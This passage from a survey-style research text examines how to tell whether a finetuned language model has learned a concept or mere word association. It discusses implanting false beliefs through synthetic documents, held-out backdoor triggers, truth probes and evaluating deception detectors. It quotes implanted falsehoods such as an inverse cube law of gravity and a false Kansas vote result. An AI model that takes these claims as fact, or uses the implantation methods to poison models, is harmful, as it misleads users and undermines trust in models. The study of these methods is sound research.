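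This result doesn't contradict the experiments with tags and news sources, because the training data differed. In those experiments, sources conflicted with other text, and telling the sources apart helped the model predict that text. Here, every synthetic document in a given version supported the same claim, so discounting any of them would not have improved the model's predictions. The researchers also did not test a disreputable source, and an anonymous document written in a confident technical style may still look trustworthy.

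Research on prompts suggests that models give more weight to a source's credibility when sources conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given contradictory information from different sources clearly preferred the more credible ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tested models on messages in which a user reports what a single source claimed. The correlation between the source's reliability and how far the models changed their answers was only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for its popularity. Larger and newer models did no better at taking reliability into account.

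Part of the problem was that the models judged the sources poorly. When they first rated each source, the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the researchers' measure of reliability. A model might likewise give some weight to credibility during finetuning but misjudge which documents are credible. The tests with rewritten documents can't show whether this happened, because Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the sources should look but didn't measure how credible the model found them.

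## Contexts that training never showed

A description usually implies more than the training documents spell out. If Pangolin answers in German, it should also write error messages and apologies in German, even if the documents mention only its chats about the weather. Researchers can therefore test a finetuned model in a situation that the documents don't cover, without altering its training data. A model that relies on verbatim recall should fail this test.

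This kind of test needs positive contexts, where the description implies the behavior but training contained nothing similar, and negative contexts, where the description implies that the behavior should be absent. Without negative contexts, a model passes the test even if its behavior has shifted in general. For example, a model that has started to write German everywhere will also write German when it acts as Pangolin.

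The negative contexts should closely resemble the positive ones. If Pangolin is asked to write an error message, Aardvark should get the same request, since otherwise the model might avoid German only because the format is different. Another useful negative context contains the description's words but has nothing to do with the chatbot, such as a question about real pangolins. The table uses invented percentages of German replies to show what each comparison adds.

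| Model (invented numbers) | Pangolin writes an error message | Aardvark writes an error message | A user asks what pangolins eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 80 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Model C | 80 | 5 | 65 |

Models A, B and C look identical if tested only in the positive context. Aardvark's replies reveal a general shift in model B, and the question about animals shows that model C reacts to the word "pangolin". Averaging the two negative contexts would partly hide model C's reaction, because the model would score 35% and appear moderately selective. Only model A behaves as the description implies, but it might have linked German to the name followed by a colon, so a researcher would want more than one kind of positive context.

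### Twenty-four implanted claims

The most extensive tests of this kind come from Slocum and colleagues, who used factual claims instead of chatbots. They wrote 24 claims in four classes of plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that honeybees can fly faster than 80 miles per hour when defending their colony. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. Five gave false versions of events from before the model's training data ended, and five were about later events. They expanded each claim into an account of several paragraphs, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.

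The researchers compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept a claim: prompting, direct weight editing, and synthetic document finetuning. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes some of the model's weights so that its representation of a subject leads to a new object. It might, for example, connect the best temperature for baking cakes to 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

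Each model then took six tests of how it used the claim. Three were tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant, and the other three pressured the model to give up the claim.

| Test | What the model had to do | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe | Usually used the claim, except egregious ones | Rarely used it | Usually used the claim, except egregious ones |
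| Causal implication | Describe temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery | Often used it | Rarely used it | Often used it |
| Numerical estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Often used it | Rarely used it | Often used it |
| Adversarial prompt | Answer after a warning that its training included something false | Acceptance fell substantially | Poor | Acceptance fell slightly |
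| Critique | Find what is false in a text that supports the claim | Often rejected the claim | Poor | Missed the error, except in the least plausible claims |
| Debate | Defend its answer against Claude 4 Sonnet for four turns | Often gave up the claim | Poor | Usually kept it |

The prompted model succeeds by using the claim in its prompt, so its results show how well Llama can apply a claim it does not have to remember. On the three indirect tests, the model trained on documents did almost as well without the claim in its prompt.

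Direct editing with AlphaEdit comes close to installing a bare association, because it links the representation of one phrase to another phrase. The edited models' failure is therefore some evidence that such a link isn't enough to make a model write 450 °F into the code for an oven. However, the models may have failed because the edits were poor. AlphaEdit works best on short facts with a compact subject and object, and Slocum and colleagues had to break each long account into many separate edits. They found it hard to give each edit enough context without blurring the representation it relied on, and adding more rewordings of each edit brought no consistent gain.

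Successes on claims about recent events deserve less weight than other successes. The researchers picked surprising real events and implanted accounts in which they never happened, such as one in which the Assad government in Syria survived. Llama's training data ended before these events, so the model already tended to give the implanted answer. That tendency explains much of the success. The subtle claims and the false versions of earlier events are better tests.

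### Answers several steps from the claim

One example of these indirect answers involves the subtle claim that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. The implanted account attributes this discovery to a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi. A user asked the finetuned model whether a master's program in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The model recommended them and cited Marconi's research, fictional brain scans from Stanford and a fictional hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. The edited model recommended a balance of psychology and traditional quantitative courses and mentioned none of this.

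The finetuned model's advice follows from the claim, because courses on traders' psychology are more useful if psychology moves prices measurably. But word association could also explain much of the answer. The question mentions neuroscience and trading behavior, which recur in the implanted account. Those topics could have triggered a recital of the account's details, with the recommendation as a fitting introduction. The prompted model recommended the same courses in nearly the same words, but it had the details in its prompt, so the similarity doesn't show which explanation is right.

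The estimates of tuition revenue have the same problem. For certain graduate programs in psychology and finance, the finetuned model's estimate was about $66 million, the prompted model's was $23 million and the edited model's was $23.4 million. The finetuned model's answer included the Fibonacci claim as a reason for the programs' growth. But the claim implies no particular number of programs or students, and the prompted model's estimate was much lower even though its answer also treated the claim as true. One answer per model is not enough to show whether the claim affected the estimate or was only mentioned alongside it.

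The grading favored answers that mentioned details of the false account over answers that only relied on it. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one. For estimates, it was instructed not to count an answer that leaned toward the false claim without mentioning anything specific from it. This rule keeps the judge from reading belief into a vague answer, but it could also miss a model that silently assumed hotter ovens and so estimated a larger repair budget, while counting a model that recited Marconi's name. A researcher trying to separate a learned concept from word association would want to count the first model and not the second.

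A better question has an answer that depends on the claim but doesn't occur in it. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used the false claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked roughly how many meters above sea level Canada's capital sits. The claim contains no altitude, so a model can't answer by repeating it. To give a figure in the thousands, the model has to connect the capital with the mountains and the mountains with their height. A direct link between two words in the claim couldn't produce such a figure, though a chained association from "Himalayas" to a typical altitude still could.

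Slocum and colleagues, who trained only on English documents, also translated their open questions about the claims into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models gave the implanted answer about as often as in English. This is stronger evidence against surface association than another English rewording would be, because a Korean question shares few strings with the documents apart from numbers and some names. As with "woman" and "female", however, an association between two English words could carry over to their translations. The questions were also directly about the claims. Translating the bakery questions would have tested a distant context and unfamiliar vocabulary together.

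### Pressure to give up the claim

Challenging a model's claim helps show whether the model is only playing along and would drop the claim when asked what is really true. Challenges are less useful than indirect questions for telling whether the model learned a meaning or a set of word links, because a strong enough word association would survive an argument, especially as each challenge repeats the words that trigger it.

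In August 2022, Kansans voted down an amendment that would have removed the right to abortion from the state constitution, but the account implanted in the models said they had approved it by 52% to 48%. The researchers warned each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense. The prompted and edited models gave the real result, but the model trained on documents repeated the false result and its margin.

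In the critique test, this model received a text containing the false result, along with a statement that the text came from another language model with some false beliefs. It quibbled over when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. In the debate, it conceded that the margin was narrow and the consequences contested, but did not change the result. The prompted model kept to the false result at first, but by the end called its own account "indeed problematic".

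Slocum and colleagues tested for pretending more directly by creating situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. In these situations, a model told to pretend that a claim was true used it much less, but models trained on documents kept using the subtle claims and the false accounts of earlier events. This comparison is more informative than warning a model to think carefully, because someone who is only pretending that a medicine works should stop when a patient is about to take it.

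Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and varied the length of that reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The length had almost no effect on how often the model accepted the claims. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example about cakes, it acknowledged that 350 °F is common advice but still chose 450 °F. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may not have learned to question what they already accept.

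Web pages changed the models' answers more than arguments did. When the researchers simulated a search that returned the full true account, the models accepted the implanted claims substantially less often. But a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original Llama, which had no implanted claims. The drop therefore shows that these models strongly follow documents in their prompt, and it is weak evidence that the implanted claims were shallow.

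The gravity model used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it in the critique. An experiment with only one of these tests would have found the model either thoroughly convinced or unconvinced. The model seems to have kept both accounts of gravity, and the wording of the request affected which one it used. The word-based explanations don't obviously predict this, because the text in the critique contained the words that should have triggered the false law. But the behavior is also too unstable to count as fully concept-mediated. More generally, models tended to reject egregious claims when they had to choose between the full true and false accounts side by side, and internal probes could distinguish most of these claims from true statements.

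### Answers that dropped out of the count

In most of the tests, Slocum and colleagues excluded an answer from the acceptance rate if the judge could not tell whether it fitted the false account or the true one. This is reasonable for a vague answer, but it means the rate covers only the answers the judge could classify. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 fit the false account, 10 fit the true one and 60 are ambiguous, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, although it used the claim in only 30% of its answers.

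Excluding declined questions can also hide an effect. Of the open questions about recent events, the finetuned model declined 20% as too recent, and the original model declined 50%. With 100 questions, for example, 72 of the finetuned model's 80 answers might fit the false account, and 40 of the original model's 50. The reported rates would then be 90% and 80%, a difference of 10 points. As shares of all 100 questions, they would be 72% and 40%, a difference of 32 points.

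The judge's rules also differed between tests. For downstream tasks, the judge was told to call an answer ambiguous whenever in doubt. For causal implications, it was told to treat an answer that mentioned nothing from the false account as agreeing with the true one. The first rule removes many neutral answers from the count, while the second counts them against the claim, so the rates for the two tests are not directly comparable. Sutradhar and Roger avoided part of this problem by calculating their rates over every combination of fact and question, which gave all their models the same denominator.

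### The claim where it doesn't belong

The indirect questions are positive contexts. Slocum and colleagues tested negative contexts separately by measuring how often a model brought up an implanted claim without being asked about it. One claim was that an advisory committee had unanimously recommended Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The researchers asked about closely related topics, such as how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and distant ones, such as how to choose a career in healthcare policy. They also wrote unrelated requests containing words that could lead the model to mention the claim. In one, a novelist wanted help making "committee dynamics and voting scenarios" moving.

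That last kind of request is a good test for word association because it repeats words from the documents in a context where the claim is irrelevant. A model trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes failed it. For example, it invented a character whose sister had died of ALS and who was reviewing the Relyvrio results, and it included the implanted account's figure of a 37% reduction in functional decline. Models trained this way mentioned the subject much more often than the original Llama, even in answers on distant topics.

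The ordinary web pages in the standard training data reduced the mentions, and the fixed tag reduced them further. The researchers left the tag out of the training loss, so the model learned to continue from it but not to produce it. They think the model learns to bring up the claim when it sees the tag, while still absorbing what the documents say. Even with both precautions, the trained model mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

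The model's tendency to over-mention the subject also weakens apparent evidence of self-knowledge. When the researchers told a model that it had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what that information was, the model sometimes named the implanted claim. It did so about as often when they said the information was true. Apparently, the model was only more likely to talk about the subject and had not recognized the claim as false.

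But counting mentions misses some general shifts. A model that had raised every oven temperature by 100 °F would do well on the questions about cakes, and its bread recipes might not count as mentions of the cake claim. Tests of claims about baking therefore need similar contexts where the claim should not apply, such as bread, pizza and roast chicken.

Some evidence suggests that document training does cause a broader change. Sutradhar and Roger asked finetuned versions of Qwen3-8B whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. The fictional things included invented names that no model could have seen. Models that were each trained on documents about one false fact lost the original model's ability to tell the real things from the fictional ones. Perhaps training on confident accounts of something unreal makes a model more likely to accept other unreal things. Sutradhar and Roger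 describe training on 10,000 synthetic documents and mention no ordinary web text, so the precautions used by Slocum and colleagues might reduce the effect.

### From behavior to name

The reversed test by Imran and colleagues, in which a model sees a chatbot's replies and has to name the chatbot, also uses a context that training never showed. They call it out-of-context abduction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation. Here, the observation is a series of German replies in the prompt, and the explanation is that Pangolin wrote them. To infer this, the model has to use a description that occurs only in its training data.

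The researchers presented the example replies as the tested model's own answers to yes-or-no questions from a public dataset, then asked the model for its name and how it generally behaves. They ran 100 conversations for each number of example replies. Control versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had not trained on the descriptions, showed no ability to identify themselves as the chatbots. This is unsurprising, since nobody would guess the name Pangolin from German text, but it does rule out the possibility that the models could guess the answer without that training.

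The more important comparison is with the conversations that had no example replies. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin in 49% of those, because training had made it prone to do so whatever the context. With German replies, the rate rose to at least 84%, which took the odds from about 1 to 1 to more than 5 to 1. GPT-4o named Axolotl, the next most common choice, in under 1% of the conversations with German replies. The general tendency to answer Pangolin therefore explains a good part of the 84%, but the increase from 49% came from the German replies.

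There is no such evidence for the other two chatbots. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after replies full of words beginning with vowels than with no replies. Imran and colleagues note that the names Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens to write than Pangolin, which may make them harder to produce. But GPT-4o also described these chatbots' behavior less accurately than Pangolin's, so name length can't be the whole explanation. German is also much easier to spot than a preference for vowels.

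The word "German" need not appear in the prompt, so the model has to recognize the language itself. It can't succeed by verbatim recall or by directly linking words in the prompt to words in the descriptions. It could still succeed in two steps, going from German text to the word "German" and from that word to "Pangolin". The model had practised the second step, because the training data included questions such as which chatbot suits users who want replies in German, so it only had to add the first.

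Imran and colleagues describe questions that could distinguish reasoning from a close association between name and behavior. One is "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?" A model relying on the association would still answer "Pangolin", while a model that reasoned about the descriptions should choose another name. Another is whether the model is named after an amphibian, which requires a further step after finding the name. French replies would also be a useful test, because GPT-4o should not call itself Pangolin after them. If it did, it would have learned to connect the name with foreign languages in general.

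### New facts and new triggers

Researchers can also leave the claim, rather than the context, out of training. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by its fact in the tag, then tested the model with tagged facts that were not in training. Because the prompt contains the fact, this tests whether the model learned from many examples to treat any tagged claim as true, rather than whether it can act on a remembered description.

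On simple questions about held-out facts, the original model acted on a claim in the prompt without attributing it to the prompt 9% of the time. This rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Associations between particular words in the training documents can't explain the increase, because the documents did not discuss the test facts. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

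The choice of learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, shows why negative contexts are useful. When the tag contained a false fact, three learning rates produced the same results within 64 training steps. Without the tag, the model should have been no more inclined to accept the fact than before training. Only the lowest rate met this condition, while the two higher ones made the model accept false facts even without the tag. Positive contexts alone would have given no reason to prefer the lowest rate.

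*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) tests models on held-out triggers, where a trigger is a feature of a prompt that switches on a trained behavior. A model trains on examples that pair some triggers with a behavior, and is then tested on new triggers that fit the same pattern. If it responds to them, it can't merely have memorized a list of triggers. Because the model trains on demonstrations rather than descriptions, this work tests whether it can extract a rule from examples, but doesn't show whether it can follow a rule it has only read about.

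The design would transfer easily to descriptions. A researcher could train a model on statements that Pangolin answers in German whenever the user mentions a river, with only the Nile and the Danube as examples, and then test it on prompts that mention the Mekong. Prompts that mention lakes or mountains would serve as negative contexts. A model that had learned only the two names should answer all of these prompts in English, and one that associated German with geography should answer them all in German.

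### How far is far enough

A context that seems new to the researcher may already appear in the training documents. Slocum and colleagues used a generator designed to vary the type of document and the idea behind it. Among 40,000 documents about cakes baked at 450 °F, some may well discuss worn-out ovens or burns in commercial kitchens. The accounts used to generate the documents also spelled out some of each claim's consequences, so the training data could contain the answers to questions about implications.

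Even the more remote tasks can share vocabulary with the documents. One task about the Fibonacci claim asked the model to debug a trading program, which is very different from reading a news article. But the request mentioned that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around certain "retracement levels", and the implanted account uses nearly the same key words to describe retail trades and orders that cluster around Fibonacci retracement levels.

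This overlap makes one of the study's results harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts they used. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same account. Greater variety made little difference on direct questions but substantially improved results on the indirect tests. The researchers conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. But diverse documents also cover more situations, so one of them is more likely to resemble the test, which could also explain the improvement.

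Measuring the overlap between test questions and training documents would help to show whether a model is acting on a learned concept or on matching words. Sutradhar and Roger screened their test facts by cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, and excluded any fact that scored above 0.85 against a training fact. This guards against near-duplicate facts, but it doesn't compare the test questions with the training documents, which is the comparison that matters for a single implanted claim. A researcher could find the most similar document for each question, once by shared words and once by meaning, and check whether the model succeeds less often as the similarity falls.

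A fall in accuracy on remote questions would not be conclusive, because those questions are often harder. Working out a bakery's budget from the claim takes more steps than working out the temperature of its ovens, and a model that understands the claim may still make a mistake along the way. Comparison with the prompted model can correct for this, because that model read no training documents and its success on a question depends on how hard the question is to answer from the claim itself. If the finetuned model fell behind the prompted model mainly on questions that overlap little with the training documents, it would probably be relying on familiar text. If the gap stayed the same, surface association would be a less likely explanation. The most direct check is to retrain the model without any documents that discuss, say, oven maintenance, then ask about the maintenance budget again.

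## Reading the concept from the model's activations

In most of the tests so far, researchers infer what a model has learned from the text it produces. They can also look for a learned claim in the model's activations. If a model has learned that Pangolin answers in German, rather than only associating the two words, some pattern in its activations may mark the claim as true, as it would for an ordinary fact such as Rome being in Italy. Researchers usually look for such a pattern with a linear probe.

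### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, a researcher writes a few hundred statements about things the model knows well, half of them true and half false. The researcher then runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer of the network and one position in the text, often the last token. Each statement yields a list of several thousand numbers, called h. The next step is to fit a classifier:

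p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns w·h + b into a probability p, which is 0.73 if w·h + b is 1 and 0.05 if it is −3. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on statements left out of the fitting.

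That last step is essential because a linear classifier with thousands of weights can almost always fit a few hundred examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Researchers keep the probe linear because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, whereas a linear one can only take a weighted sum of the activations.

A high score on held-out statements shows that a probe can read the information from the activations, but not that the model's behavior depends on it. For example, a probe might be able to read the length of a prompt even if the length has no effect on the reply.

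Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a related gap between how four open-weight models described themselves and how they acted. They derived directions in the activations from descriptions of personality traits, such as that someone "seeks thrills and adventure", and added them to the activations while the models answered questionnaires or played two games that involve risking a reward to gain more. These directions affected the questionnaire answers clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but affected risk-taking in the games clearly more in none of 40. A finetuned model could similarly represent Pangolin as a German speaker when asked about Pangolin, yet reply in English in that role.

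### Truth probes on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues applied truth probes to the Llama 3.3 70B models in which they had implanted false claims. They trained the probes on 200 true and false statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts things into 14 categories. One item consists of a statement that Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a Colombian airline, two possible categories, and an answer. The item is true when the answer is "company". The researchers used the activations at the final token in layer 35 and checked that the probes also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

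They then turned multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim into pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the real answer. A pair counted towards the implanted claim only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false. A probe that guessed each label independently at random would meet this condition 25% of the time.

The models trained on synthetic documents scored high on this measure for most claims, but not for egregious ones such as the inverse cube law of gravity. Training on the documents had therefore usually changed how the model represented the real fact as well as the false one. Vocabulary shared with the probe's training items is unlikely to explain the high scores, because statements about airlines and artists have little in common with questions about cakes.

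However, models that had only read the claim in a persuasive prompt also scored high, although they often gave it up when challenged. A "true" result from the probe is therefore not evidence of a lasting belief. When Slocum and colleagues warned the models that they had been finetuned on something false, the score fell more for the prompted models than for those trained on documents. When the answers were ordinary chat replies instead of multiple-choice letters, the implanted claims scored lower, and even the original Llama often appeared to accept them. The researchers suggest that the probes may not work as well on chat replies.

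Word association could also explain the results of these probes. In the DBpedia items, the true answer is usually also the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a probe trained on them could be detecting likelihood instead of truth. Finetuning on documents about cakes baked at 450 °F makes "450" a more likely answer, whether the model has learned a claim or only a link between words. A researcher could check this by applying the same probe to a model trained on documents that deny the claim in every sentence. If the probe still classified 450 °F as true, it would probably be responding to the words.

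### Searching for any difference from real facts

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they looked for a direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements instead of using a truth direction found elsewhere. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on layer 15 activations from statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The true implanted facts served as a control because they came from the same kind of synthetic documents as the false ones. A probe that had only learned to recognize recent synthetic training would wrongly class them as false.

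The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including the egregious claims. They missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five false versions of earlier events. When the researchers left out the true implanted facts, the probes could also use traces of the synthetic training, and they detected more of the false versions of earlier events. They still classified some of those claims, and all the claims about later events, as genuine.

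The failures on earlier events are more informative, because for later events the model had no real fact that could conflict with the implanted version. The test does not fully support Slocum and colleagues' description of the undetected claims as "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. Each probe had to find a direction that worked across 59 other facts, so it could have missed a direction specific to the Kansas vote.

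The probes' successes are not clear evidence of disbelief either. Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Some features that counted towards "false" responded to conspiracy theories and geographical errors, as they should, but another responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as circling the moon at the speed of a snail. Two features that counted towards "true" responded to descriptions of what is normal or conventional.

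The researchers suspect that these last features reflect a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contain words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have identified some implanted claims by the tone of their documents. The true implanted facts control for this only if the documents about them contain such words equally often, and true facts may be less surprising.

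### Checking a probe for shortcuts

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, introduced in 2019, test whether a probe can learn random labels as well as the real ones. If it can, it may have learned the real labels without finding the property they stand for.

For example, a researcher could write 20 rewordings of the description of each of 50 chatbots, then use one coin toss per chatbot to label all its rewordings. The researcher would train the probe on 15 rewordings per chatbot and test it on the other five. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognizing the chatbots. If it scored 95% on random labels and 97% on real ones, the 97% would be little evidence that it detects truth. If its score on random labels were only 55%, the real labels would have to correspond to something easier to find in the activations. A separate coin toss for every rewording would not work as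 a control, because nothing the probe learned in training would help it on the test.

Slocum and colleagues ruled out this kind of recognition by testing on facts that the probe had not seen, since recognizing a claim about cakes doesn't help with a claim about Kansas. But a probe can still rely on features that different facts share, such as length or tone. To check for this, researchers can test the probe on a new topic and measure how many words that topic shares with the training topics.

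Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied how models judge sources. The models read workplace messages in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source described either a statistical method that suited the question or technical jargon from an unrelated field. Pradhan and Goley trained probes to distinguish the suitable methods from the unrelated jargon on one topic (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested them on another. The study concerned information in prompts, not finetuning, but any probe can be tested on a new topic in this way.

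Word overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. "Pangolin answers in German" and "Pangolin replies in German" share three of five words, or 60%. Descriptions of unsuitable methods from different topics overlapped by at most 17.1%.

Pradhan and Goley measured the probes' success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. The table shows the results for two models with 32 billion parameters. The columns marked "adjusted" show the AUC after they removed the direction in the activations that tracks the proportion of technical terms.

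| Trained on, tested on | Word overlap | Qwen | Qwen, adjusted | OLMo | OLMo, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, marketing | 9.4% | 0.985 | 0.773 | 0.980 | 0.662 |
| Marketing, venture capital | 9.4% | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 1.000 |
| Venture capital, public health | 12.1% | 0.712 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 0.707 |
| Public health, venture capital | 12.1% | 0.578 | 0.994 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
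| Marketing, public health | 17.1% | 0.911 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Public health, marketing | 17.1% | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.975 | 0.969 |
| Average | | 0.830 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.890 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that shared vocabulary can't explain the transfer between topics. The averages support this conclusion, and the two topics with the least overlap have some of the highest scores. But they state the result as an AUC of at least 0.58, a very weak lower bound. At the lowest score, 0.578, the probe ranks about 58 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. On its own, that score would be poor evidence that the model represents suitable methods in the same way across topics.

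Jargon may explain why the probe trained on public health scored so low on venture capital. The unsuitable methods contained more jargon than the suitable ones in venture capital and marketing, but less in public health. The probe could therefore have learned to treat jargon as a sign of a suitable method, which would be wrong for venture capital. Removing the jargon direction raised that score to 0.994. It also lowered OLMo's score from 0.980 to 0.662 when the probe was trained on venture capital and tested on marketing, so the individual scores are much less stable than the averages. The scores also rest on only a few different texts, because each topic used fixed wording for each kind of method.

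Low word overlap doesn't rule out every verbal shortcut. Two texts could share only a tenth of their words and still share the few that reveal the answer. Jaccard similarity also doesn't count related words, such as "woman" and "female", as matches.

Testing on a new topic can, however, change the conclusion. Pradhan and Goley also trained probes to tell possible statistics from impossible ones, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample. The probe for OLMo reached an AUC of 0.995 within venture capital, but the average was only 0.56 when tested across topics. A researcher who had held out examples but not topics might have concluded that OLMo represents whether statistics are valid, when the probe had detected something specific to one kind of example, perhaps the unusual digits.

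Pradhan and Goley report average transfer AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 for the probes for impossible statistics when the models saw a claim by itself. These averages count an AUC of 0 as 1, because a probe that gets every pair backwards still separates the two groups. Without this adjustment, the averages would be about 0.40 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The activations did contain relevant information, but a direction that means "impossible" in one topic and "possible" in another is not a general representation of validity, and the same standard should apply to truth probes.

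### The problem of ground truth

Even a probe that passes these checks needs validating on cases where the researcher already knows what the model believes. Researchers can reasonably assume, for example, that Llama believes an airline is a company. They can be much less sure what a model believes about an implanted claim, which is what the probe is meant to measure.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest. Labelling these examples requires knowing what the model believes, because a model that says something false may be mistaken. They had hoped to avoid this difficulty by training a model on synthetic documents to give it a known belief. But the researcher then has to check that the training worked, using the same methods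 as for any other belief. They cite the mixed results of Slocum and colleagues as an example.

The gravity model, which accepted the inverse cube law in some tests and rejected it in others, shows how this becomes circular. If a probe classed the law as false, a researcher could conclude either that the model never believed it or that the probe was wrong. The model's behavior can't show which is true, because the reason for using a probe was that this behavior was inconsistent.

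Prompts make the labels even less certain. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the identity. When they gave it less plausible roles from a test of honesty, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. They suggest that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself. The persuasive prompts used by Slocum and colleagues might also have changed what their model believed. If so, their probes were right to class the claims as true, but only while the prompt was present.

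Smith and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief helps predict what it does. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary, so a probe's failure to find one would not outweigh consistent behavior.

One reply to the ground-truth objection is that researchers don't need a perfect reference case if several independent measures agree. The measures largely agree on the egregious claims, since models tended to reject them under scrutiny and both kinds of probe separated them from real facts. The measures agree less well on the subtle claims, which models defended under pressure even though the stricter probes could still distinguish them from true statements.

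Agreement between two measures is also weaker evidence of belief when both can be wrong for the same reason. If training only makes the model more likely to answer "450", a direct question and a truth probe could both wrongly indicate belief. An indirect question, such as the one about a bakery's maintenance budget, would be a better second measure.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of establishing what a model believes by comparing two models. They could train one on statements that Pangolin answers in German and the other on statements that it never does, with the vocabulary otherwise matched, and then apply the same truth probe to "Pangolin answers in German" in both. A higher score in the first model would show that the activations reflect what the training text claimed, even if researchers couldn't tell whether either model believes it.

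## Changing activations and limiting what training can change

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's behavior. To test for an effect, researchers can change the activations directly. If Pangolin's German replies depend on an internal representation of the claim that Pangolin answers in German, changing that representation should change the replies even if the prompt stays the same.

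Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called the mediator. The following test on Pangolin is a proposal with invented numbers. As in the comparison just proposed for truth probes, a researcher would use two copies of the same model. Model 1 would be trained on statements saying that Pangolin answers in German, and model 0 on statements saying that it never does. Both would get the same question about the weather, addressed to Pangolin. The mediator would be the activations at one layer, at the last token of the name "Pangolin".

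Let m₁ and m₀ be the activations that the two models produce there. Let Y(d, m) be the log-odds that model d replies in German when the researcher sets those activations to m. Then

total effect = Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₀)

indirect effect = Y(0, m₁) − Y(0, m₀)

The total effect is the difference between the two models. The indirect effect is the change in model 0 when the researcher copies in model 1's activations and changes nothing else. Suppose model 1 replies in German 80% of the time and model 0 does so 1% of the time, which is a total effect of 5.98 nats. If model 0 replies in German 40% of the time with the copied activations, the indirect effect is 4.19 nats, or 70% of the total. The other 30% depends on differences elsewhere in the network.

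A large indirect effect would show where in the model the behavior arises, but not what the activations represent. Word association should contribute little to the difference because the two sets of statements have matched vocabulary. A further check would be to train a third model on statements that Pangolin answers in Dutch, then copy its activations into model 0, which should reply in Dutch. If model 0 replied in German or gibberish, the copying would only have disturbed it.

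### Codenames for cities and functions

The experiments closest to this proposal changed activations in models that had learned from examples, not descriptions. Two of the tasks those experiments used come from *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), who finetuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered observations about things with uninformative codenames.

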